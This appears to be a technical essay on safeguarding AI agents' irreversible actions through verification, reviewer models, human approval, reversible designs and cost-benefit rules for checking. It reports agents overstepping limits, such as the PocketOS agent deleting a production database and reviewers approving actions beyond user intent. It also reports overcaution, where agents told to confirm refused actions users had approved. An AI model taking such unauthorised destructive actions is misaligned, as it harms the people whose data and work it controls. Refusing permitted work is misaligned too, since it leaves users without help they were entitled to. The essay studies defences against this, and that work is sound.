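Written rules can't cover every mistake, so someone or something has to judge whether the action makes sense. A model can do this, but an agent's review of its own work is weak. *VReAct* (2026) uses "verification" only for a verdict from a component other than the one that produced the action. That component could be an ordinary program, a separate model, or the same model in a new call with restricted input.

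In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents find their own errors. They studied ten agents on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state on a fresh system, and graded it with the official tests. They then compared the grade with what the agent had concluded from its own checks.

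| Measure, averaged over ten agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its solution | 99.5% |
| Check found an error when the solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| Solution was wrong when the check reported an error | 92.7% |
| Solution was right when the check found no error | 51.5% |
| Agent repaired an error it had found | 49.4% |

An agent that reports an error in its own work is usually right and should stop. Finding no error is much weaker evidence that the work is correct. The 51.5% is low partly because many of the first solutions were wrong, so it would be higher for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. About 90% of correct solutions passed the agent's check, compared with roughly 39% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.3. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of error from 5% to about 2%. The benefit is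 probably smaller before an irreversible action, since these agents could run their solutions and inspect the results.

A separate reviewer can approve a wrong action or reject a correct one. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes model verifiers that miss clear mistakes, and others so strict that they make a web agent fail a task it was doing correctly. The "agreement bias" in the paper's title is the first problem, a tendency to approve whatever the agent did.

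Review seems to work best when the reviewer has to gather new facts and look for evidence against the action. In *ACCORD* (2026), a separate agent pauses every action that changes something. It goes back over the earlier context, makes read-only calls, and approves the action only if its arguments, the records it refers to and the user's constraints all check out. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, object that a wrong action can pass every check that asks whether it is right. Their method, BLACKSWAN, has three steps:

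1. The model states what the action should accomplish.
2. Before reading anything new, it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong. Each has to point to a particular part of the code.
3. It tests every item on the list against what it has already read or with new read-only calls. If any of them is confirmed, the software withholds the action and the agent drafts another.

In the test accounts example, the model might write that the command removes only the staff's test accounts. The list could then include "the filter matches customers whose domain contains 'test'", which the query that groups rows by domain would confirm.

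Oh and colleagues tested both methods on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld's 417 harder tasks that agents based on Qwen3.5-27B completed, with and without the model's extended reasoning.

| Method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

ACCORD's code wasn't available, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, which reports a somewhat higher 69.8%. That still leaves a large gap. They also separately varied whether the model looked for errors or for things that had to be true, and whether it fixed the list in advance. With a list fixed in advance, the success rate was 81.6% for errors and 76.0% for things that had to be true. Without one, the rates were nearly the same (72.7% and 72.6%). A reviewer that comes up with doubts during the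 review may raise only those it can easily dismiss.

BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. In AppWorld, a rejection only leads to another draft, but it would be a nuisance if it interrupted a person each time. The gain was also smaller with a stronger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which went from 77.5% to 83.5%. Current leading models may gain even less.

A review like this could have caught the July mistake if the software had recognised the command as one that changes data. The documentation explained what a shadow database was for, and a query would have shown that this one was full of data. Antipov reports that within minutes the agent stopped to assess possible damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. So the agent could recognise the problem from the result, but it needed to look at the database before running the command.

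### When the world changes after the check

A check can be correct and still be out of date when the agent acts. Suppose a salesperson turns one of the test accounts into a real client's account just after the agent inspects the list. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use, in which the agent reads or validates something in one step and assumes in the next that it hasn't changed.

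In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when another program changes the data between a check and the write that follows it. They tested 16 operations, such as deleting files and revoking access, in a PostgreSQL database. When they forced a change in that gap, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, with or without a separate check. When the write itself contained the necessary condition, there were no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials. Such collisions are much rarer in practice than in these forced trials, but including the condition in the write adds almost no overhead.

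For the test accounts, the software would delete only the IDs it had checked and repeat the most important condition in the same command:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (101, 102, 107) AND last_payment_at IS NULL;
```

The real list would have all 180 IDs. If one of these customers has paid in the meantime, the database does not delete that customer's row. This works because the payment date is in the row that the command deletes. Conditions that depend on other tables or outside services need more coordination, such as locking the other records.

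The software could instead refuse to delete any row that has changed at all since the check. That is easier to set up, because many databases can keep a version number for each row, but it is over-cautious. In Zheng and colleagues' test, version numbers blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe after a forced change to the row, while specific conditions blocked none of them. But the specific conditions let through all five extra hazards that they didn't mention. If the software uses version numbers, it should record them itself when it reads the rows. When it relied on the number that the model wrote down, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes copied the number wrongly and happened to match the new version.

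### When the action may already have happened

An agent may send a payment and get a timeout instead of a receipt. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through before the connection broke. If the agent tries again without checking, it may pay twice. Resampling doesn't help either, because every sample starts from the same error message.

The safer procedure is called verify-before-retry. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a program that checks whether the intended result already exists and gets one of three answers:

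- If the result is there, the program reports success and doesn't retry.
- If it is definitely absent, the program sends the request again.
- If the program can't tell, it waits and checks again, since some systems take a while to show a change.

The check has to cover the whole result, because an invoice record may exist but lack its amount. The program also gives each request an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it.

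Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested verify-before-retry with a small Gemini model on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried produced duplicates in 72% of runs on a task that included sending a welcome message, and in 76% on an invoicing task. Verify-before-retry reduced both to 20%. It also raised the reported success rate on the first task from 64% to 100%. That task called for exactly one welcome message, so the success score apparently didn't count every duplicate as a failure.

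Most of the benefit seems to come from checking rather than from retrying more carefully. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%, compared with about 72% and 28% for the full method. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to retry a payment automatically.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the approximate time. If the agent's language model rewords a message before retrying, or enough time passes, recomputing the key will produce a different one, and the receiving system will treat the retry as a new request. The software should therefore create the key once, before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry.

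## Asking a person, declining, or making the step reversible

When the draws for a deletion disagree, or a check finds paying customers among the test accounts, the agent should first run any read-only query that could resolve the question. Sometimes no query can, as when the database shows that 32 of the 212 accounts are outside example.com but not which of those 32 the staff created. The agent can then ask someone who knows, leave the accounts alone, or hide them reversibly.

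### Confirming every change with the user

The SABER safeguard of Cuadron and colleagues asks the user to confirm every mutating action. A main model works on the task, and an auxiliary model, which can be a second copy of the same one, handles the confirmation:

1. The main model proposes an action, and the auxiliary model decides whether it would change anything. If not, the action runs at once.
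2. If it would, the auxiliary model adds a short reminder of the relevant rules and tool limits to the main model's reasoning, because models tend to lose track of early instructions in a long conversation.
3. The auxiliary model restates the tool call in plain language, with its preconditions and intended effects, and asks the user to confirm it.
4. The main model reads the reply and either carries out the call or revises it.

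The auxiliary model also summarises the conversation in blocks and retrieves only the most relevant ones, so that confirmations don't crowd out everything else. In step 4, SABER executes the action that follows the user's reply without asking again. This prevents endless confirmation, but it is risky. If the user rejects a deletion and the agent writes a new filter, SABER runs the new deletion without anyone having approved it.

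The table shows the percentage of τ-bench tasks that each model completed without and with SABER, averaged over three runs. In the corrected versions, Cuadron and colleagues fixed wrong reference answers and vague instructions.

| Tasks | Qwen3-Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 49.3 → 63.3 | 45.3 → 62.6 | 51.3 → 56.0 |
| Shop, original | 64.3 → 71.6 | 77.1 → 76.5 | 73.3 → 78.3 |
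| Airline, corrected | 58.5 → 78.2 | 78.9 → 82.0 | 72.1 → 80.3 |
| Shop, corrected | 66.9 → 77.7 | 81.4 → 83.0 | 82.3 → 81.0 |

Qwen3 improved everywhere. The two stronger models gained less on the corrected tasks, and Claude did slightly worse on the corrected shop tasks. GPT-5's gain on airline tasks shrank from 17.3 points to 3.1 after the corrections, so much of the original gain may have depended on flaws in the tasks. On software-repair tasks with no user to ask, Qwen3's score rose from 42.6% to 45.1% with the reminder alone, without confirmation.

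The reminder seems to help about as much as asking the user to confirm. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3 rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder, to 68.7% with confirmation, and to 78.7% with both. On the shop tasks, each reached about 81% alone, but the two together reached only 77.7%. All of these versions also summarised the conversation, and it is unknown how much of the gain came from the summaries. A company could try the reminder first, since it takes none of the user's time.

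Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer who answered the questions, following written instructions that specified what the customer wanted. It reads every message and never gets bored. The trial therefore can't show whether a real customer would read the fourth confirmation as carefully as the first, or would notice a mistake in it.

### How real people answer

The largest body of evidence on real people comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they object when they read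 something they can judge.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests after seeing too many. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they didn't understand it, or didn't care much about damage to a test environment that wasn't theirs. A developer might check a command more carefully if it affected their own company's customer table.

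Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with auto mode, in which a model reviews risky actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The reviewing model did worse in Anthropic's earlier test on harder cases, letting through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

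People who tire of requests also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

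An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would ask much less often. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic considers an upper bound, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls would ask about eight of them. At the rates Cuadron and colleagues measured, SABER would ask about 140 to 180. The 0.8% is rough, because Claude judged each call in isolation and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. A customer service agent that sends emails all day would make a much higher share of irreversible calls.

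Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. It found that experienced users auto-approve actions more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) similarly wanted some checkpoints during a long task, but one would rather have done the work themselves than check every step. Watching and interrupting works well for reversible changes, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

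*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a limited supply that every request uses up, although its supporting results come from a model, not people. An experiment with people suggests that fewer requests don't automatically get better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, while another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

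The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. That group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so it is unclear why this group blocked less, but evidently asking less often is not enough, and the request also has to help the person decide.

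### What a request should contain

Many approval requests show a command, and the person has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. An action can also look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

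Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers. Each person saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
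| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance. Even with the best request, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They also took twice as long as with the short description and reported a heavier workload. Real users might do worse, since they would rarely see a dangerous request and so have less reason to stay alert.

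The best-performing request followed four principles. It quoted the user's original instruction, gave the exact action, stated the combined effect of that action and the steps before it, and linked each claim to evidence while showing any gaps. For the test accounts, such a request might read:

> You asked me to "Remove the test accounts from the customer database." This would permanently delete 212 customers and their orders from the live database. Of these, 180 have addresses at example.com. The other 32 don't, and three of them have paid an invoice. I have not confirmed whether last night's backup can be restored. Should I delete only the 180, show you the other 32, or cancel?

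A salesperson who can't read SQL could answer this request. The software should fill in the numbers and the database name from its own queries instead of letting the agent write them. If the PocketOS agent had written its own request, it might have asked for permission to delete a staging volume, and Crane could reasonably have agreed. The approval should also cover only the listed customer IDs, so that any change to the list requires a new approval.

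### Setting the threshold for asking

A company also has to decide how much doubt should trigger a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method for deciding this in robots that follow written instructions. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which one. The system, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the software keeps those above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

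The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected $N$ example situations in which they knew the right option. For each situation $i$, they calculated how far the model was from certainty about that option:

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(\text{right option})$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model's probability. They then sorted these scores from smallest to largest. If the company will tolerate a failure rate of $\epsilon$, the cutoff $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. With $N = 400$ examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, the cutoff is the 341st score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1.

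The kept options will then include the right one in at least 85% of new situations on average, even if the model's probabilities are very inaccurate. But the new situations have to resemble the examples, and the person has to answer correctly. Anthropic's testers give good reason to doubt that people will answer simple yes-or-no requests correctly. Choosing between named options may hold people's attention better, although Ren and colleagues simply assumed that people would help faithfully.

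The method worked but relied on frequent human help. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it requested help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

Irreversible actions need much lower failure rates than 15% or 25%, and guaranteeing them takes more examples. The position in the sorted list can't exceed $N$, so the formula works only if $\epsilon$ is at least $1/(N+1)$. With 400 examples, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee is about one in 400. To guarantee one in 1,000, a company would need 999 past decisions with known right answers. With fewer, the agent would have to ask a person every time. The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold overall even if the agent fails often at a rare kind of deletion.

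Ren and colleagues also tried replacing the model's probabilities with how often it chose each option in 20 draws with varied prompts. This worked well in some settings, but sometimes the model never chose the right option, which then received a probability of zero. An agent that uses draws to write the options in its question to a person should therefore always include a choice like "none of these".

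### Leaving the action undone

If nobody is available, or the person doesn't know the answer, the agent should abstain, because someone can still delete the accounts tomorrow but may not be able to restore them once they're gone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the usual ways of scoring agents discourage abstaining. Many tests give the same credit for a lucky guess as for a verified answer and none for a correct pause. Companies that track completion rates create the same incentive.

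Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose "informed abstention", in which the agent blocks its next tool call, says exactly what is missing, and starts a way to get it. They list three reasons to stop:

- A required input is missing. If a manager says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the company has two Sarahs, the agent should ask which one.
- The agent can't confirm a fact it depends on, such as whether a server has restarted. It should make one limited check and hand the task to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
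- Nobody has approved this particular commitment. The agent should prepare the action, state what it will change, and ask.

An agent told to ask first can become nearly useless, even when the user has already given permission. In a small test of this approach, GPT-4o carried out 19 of 24 actions that the user had explicitly approved, but only one when given a general instruction to avoid guessing and confirm sensitive operations. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from seven to two. When software enforced the three conditions instead, GPT-4o carried out 22 and Opus 19. But this version's instructions also told the models not to ask again once the user had agreed, which may explain much of the improvement.

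An agent can decline one step and still do the rest of the task. In the test-accounts example, the draws differ only on the 32 addresses outside example.com. The agent could delete the other 180 and leave the 32 for the staff, with a note saying what it found and what they need to decide. This partial deletion should pass the same checks as any other deletion. Delay can also do harm. If a supplier's payment is due today, an agent that waits until Monday may cost the company a late fee.

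### Making the action reversible

Engineers can also change the system so that fewer actions are permanent. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab argues that accidental deletions are caused by bad tools rather than unskilled operators. After the PocketOS deletion, he applied the same reasoning to agents and wrote that destructive actions should have undo paths. Unlike resampling and confirmation, an undo path still works if every draw repeats the same mistake and a tired person approves it, provided that somebody notices in time.

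| Technique | What the software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Hides the data and erases it only after a set period | Somebody has to notice before the period ends |
| Draft | Saves a message or payment for a person to release | The person may release it without reading |
| Delayed sending | Waits a few minutes before sending | The delay may be too short to notice a mistake |
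| Staged rollout | Applies a change to a small group first | A small group may not reveal a rare problem |
| Snapshot | Copies the current state before a change | Restoring the copy erases later work |
| Compensating transaction | Runs another action to offset the first | Some effects of the first action remain |

For the test accounts, soft deletion needs a column that records when an account was deleted:

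```
UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE id IN (101, 102, 107);
```

The rest of the company's software ignores accounts with a date in this column, and a separate program erases them after, say, 30 days. The agent's own credentials should not allow it to run `DELETE`. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting data, which Railway's did not at the time of the PocketOS deletion.

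Soft deletion can also cause problems. An anonymous Railway customer reports in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that they couldn't set up a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted toward a storage limit. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to discover the mistake. The Philadelphia police didn't hear about the false tip for more than eleven weeks, so a 48-hour window wouldn't have helped.

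A staged rollout limits the damage more reliably than it reveals the mistake. A first batch of ten random accounts would probably miss the three paying customers, just as a random sample of ten rows would. If it did, nobody would complain, and the company might wrongly conclude that the filter was safe.

*Cordon* (2026) extends the idea of a draft to a whole task. Its software records the agent's local changes so that it can reverse them, and holds back anything that would reach the outside world. When the agent finishes, the software checks all the steps together, then either releases the effects or cancels everything. This could catch the invoice file, which looks wrong only in light of an earlier step. But if the agent needs a customer's reply before it can continue, the software has to send the email before the final check.

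Tasks that can't wait in this way can use compensating transactions, which are actions that undo earlier steps. Databases have used them since the 1980s in a pattern called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating transaction. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't rent a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. Kang and colleagues describe two versions for language-model agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate agent can reverse them.

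If a language model devises the compensation, that choice can also be wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on a model to choose both the compensating tool and its inputs, either of which the model may hallucinate. An agent that has cancelled the wrong booking might then rebook the wrong flight. It is safer for engineers to define each action's compensation beforehand. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach, requiring a stated compensation for each action with side effects. It also warns that undoing one agent's steps may require coordination with other agents working at the same time.

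No technique can make people forget what they have read or give back time they have lost. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments and messages often have no literal undo, because their effects lie outside the agent's control. Railway could restore PocketOS's data but not the lost Saturday, and a refund may not repair the supplier's trust. A delay before sending only postpones the point at which the action becomes permanent, so the software should finish its checks and get answers to any questions before the delay ends. If nobody answers, the message should stay in drafts.

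## How much checking is worth its cost

An agent that ran every check before every deletion, and asked a person about every doubt, would be slow and expensive. A check is worth running if the losses it prevents are, on average, larger than its cost. Staff time is often a larger part of that cost than computing, because a person has to look into every alarm, including the false ones.

### The expected-loss rule

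Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, and $L$ the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. A check flags a share $d$ of wrong actions and a share $f$ of right ones. Running the check costs $C$, and each flagged action takes someone's time, worth $A$.

Without the check, the company loses $pL$ on average. With it, the company loses $(1-d)pL$ to the mistakes that slip through, and also pays $C$ every time and $A$ at each alarm. The check is therefore worth running if

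$$p\,d\,L \;>\; C + A\,\big[\,p\,d + (1-p)\,f\,\big]$$

The left side is the average loss avoided. The expression in brackets is the chance of an alarm, real or false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent's proposals to delete test accounts are wrong 2% of the time. Resampling the decision costs $0.30 per proposal. The samples disagree on half of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones, and each disagreement goes to a person, whose review costs $20. That person reviews 5.9% of all proposals (1% that are wrong and 4.9% that are right), which adds an average of $1.18 and brings the whole check to $1.48 per proposal. The check prevents one wrong deletion per 100 proposals, so it is worth its cost if a wrong deletion would cost more than about $148.

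Deleting paying customers would surely cost more than that. With soft deletion, though, a mistake that somebody notices in time may take only ten minutes to fix, in which case the draws aren't worth running. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to ambiguous requests, where acting at once instead of asking a question may be best if the user can easily correct the result.

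False alarms account for $0.98 of the $1.48. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would lower the break-even loss to about $70, while free draws would lower it only to $118. This is a good reason to start with exact checks, such as Althoubi's tests for missing programs and malformed syntax, which raised no false alarms.

The same check is harder to justify for a more reliable agent. If only 0.2% of its deletions were wrong, false alarms would cost about as much as before, and the break-even loss would rise to roughly $1,320.

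This assumes that the person who investigates an alarm always spots a real error. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions even with the best request. At that rate, the break-even loss in the original example would be $195. If people refused only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even loss would be almost $1,100.

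### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does, a principle that Ronald Howard formalised in 1966 as the value of information. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rely on facts remembered from earlier sessions. In its example, an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

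There is a proof that as a mistake becomes more serious, the best choice can move from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without checking. Declining without checking can be best because an imperfect check leaves some risk, and if a mistake is serious enough, even passing the check doesn't make the action acceptable.

The test-accounts example gives a similar result if the company can also pay $20 to ask a person straight away and that person is always right. The table shows the average cost per proposed deletion, including the cost of mistakes that get through.

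| Cost of a wrong deletion | Act at once | Draw again, ask at an alarm | Ask every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.00 | $2.48 | $20.00 |
| $1,000 | $20.00 | $11.48 | $20.00 |
| $5,000 | $100.00 | $51.48 | $20.00 |

When a mistake would cost more than about $1,850, asking the person every time is cheapest. Using resampling to decide whether to ask is therefore most useful when a mistake would be moderately expensive. When it would be very expensive, the agent should ask whether or not the samples agree, though it can still use them to give the person something to look at, such as the rows on which they differ.

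Wang, Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a program called AMV-Guard and tested it on simulated tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. With the action and evidence held fixed, it checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss ones and 63% of the high-loss ones. In the main test it spent 34% less on checks than a non-adaptive version, and neither approved a harmful action. But two thirds of the actions in that test would have done harm if carried out, far more than a company would normally see, so the saving could be quite different in ordinary use. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a simplified version saved 21% but approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and completed slightly fewer tasks.

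### Who should do the arithmetic

A company may not be able to rely on its agent to weigh these tradeoffs by itself. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models at the time were "effectively penalty-blind", meaning that stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt hardly affected them.

Models seem to do better when they are also given the probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) used a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. The player can guess or look inside a box, but each look shrinks the prize. If each look leaves 90% of the prize, the player should guess only when more than 90% sure of a box. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best strategy when given each box's probability of holding the prize. On more realistic tasks, where agents had to estimate the probabilities themselves, they did not balance the downsides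 of checking against the risk of error well. So the surrounding software should apply the rule, or at least give the model the probabilities.

The chance of error is the hardest number to estimate. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 62 percentage points, and Ding, Tomlin and Durrett reduced it to about three by rescaling the confidence against past answers. Rescaling corrects confidence on average, but if a model was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, rescaling won't change that. A company should therefore estimate error rates from logged decisions, separately for each kind of action.

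An agent may also need less tuning if it weighs the likely benefit of a check against the effort involved. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from asking the user a question against the effort of answering it. On four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

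### What another draw adds

The $148 figure applies to the whole check, so a company can't use it to decide how many draws to buy. Under the rule in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), the stronger of two neighbouring levels of checking is worth buying only if its extra cost is less than the extra loss it avoids.

To apply this to draws, suppose half of the wrong deletions are shared errors, which every draw repeats, and the other half are flukes, which each extra draw repeats 20% of the time. Each extra draw costs $0.10 and differs from a right deletion 1.7% of the time. I invented these figures too, and chose them so that three extra draws give almost exactly the earlier result.

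| Extra draws | Wrong deletions caught | Right deletions delayed | The last draw pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 1.7% | $74 |
| 2 | 48.0% | 3.4% | $287 |
| 3 | 49.6% | 5.0% | $1,339 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 6.6% | $6,528 |

More draws can never catch more than 50% of the wrong deletions, but they keep adding false alarms. Suppose that after three extra draws the company adds the query that groups the selected rows by domain. If the query costs $0.05, finds 80% of the shared errors and wrongly flags 1% of the right deletions, it is worth adding if a mistake would cost more than about $51. A fourth draw is worth adding only if a mistake would cost more than $6,500. The query is much better value because it can find errors that the draws can't.

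Measured accuracy also levels off as samples are added. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of math problems with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Fifteen samples used fifteen times as many tokens as one, and the last twelve accounted for most of those tokens but added only 0.4 percentage points.

In theory, a verifier also has an advantage over voting when the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* cites work showing that as the gap between the two narrows, the number of samples needed grows quadratically for voting but only linearly for selection by a verifier. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the samples for a vote but only double them with a verifier. To vary the samples, *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* has the model solve a problem once in written reasoning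 and once as a program, and stops early if the two answers agree.

### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

A company can use fewer draws by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but it has to define "clear" before the first draw. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes how to do this. The investigator first chooses an acceptable risk for each wrong decision, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough for one course or the other.

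For a deletion, the software could compare two hypotheses. If the model is settled, 95% of its draws match the proposed deletion. If it is unsettled, only 60% do. The software keeps a running ratio that starts at 1:

- A matching draw multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58.
- A differing draw multiplies it by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125.
- If the company accepts a 1% risk of acting when the model is unsettled and a 5% risk of stopping when it is settled, Wald's approximate limits are 95 and 0.05. The software lets the deletion proceed at the upper limit and asks a person at the lower one.

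Ten matching draws in a row reach the upper limit. One disagreement raises the number of matches needed to 15, and two disagreements within the first four draws send the decision to a person.

Without such limits, checking the results after every draw makes chance agreement more likely. The adaptive rule of Aggarwal and colleagues, from *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), stops when the leading answer has an estimated 95% chance of being the majority, but the risk of declaring a false leader can be well above 5%. If the model is evenly split between two filters, there is a 12.5% chance that its first four draws match and the rule stops. By the seventh draw, the chance that the rule has declared a false leader is almost 19%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes an extreme version in ordinary statistics, "sampling to a foregone conclusion", in which a researcher who keeps testing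 until the result looks significant will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wald's test to math and science questions. It used 64 to 89% fewer tokens than a fixed 40 draws, usually with similar accuracy. To save tokens, the program readily stopped sampling when no answer was clearly ahead and returned the most common one. That is fine for a math test, but before an irreversible action, an agent should ask a question if no answer is clearly ahead.

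A newer method, described in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), keeps its error guarantee no matter when sampling stops. The company must fix the error level and the answer it wants to test before sampling. For a pending deletion, that answer is the proposal the software is holding back, so the proposal can't count as one of the draws. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods of this kind lose some statistical power and may need more data to reach a conclusion. Neither this method nor the adaptive rule shows that the most common answer is right.

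### Redrawing until a check passes

When a check rejects a deletion, the agent may simply write another one and try again. If the check is imperfect, this gives wrong deletions more chances to get through. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the result for independent attempts. In the symbols used earlier, the chance that the attempt which finally passes is wrong is

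$$q = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With the earlier figures, redrawing until an attempt passes the check lets a wrong deletion through only 1.1% of the time. But suppose the agent has misunderstood what a test account is, so that 90% of its attempts are wrong. A wrong deletion then goes through 45% of the time if the software asks a person at the first alarm, and 83% of the time if the agent redraws until an attempt passes. If every attempt is wrong, redrawing eventually lets one through, so the check only delays the wrong deletion.

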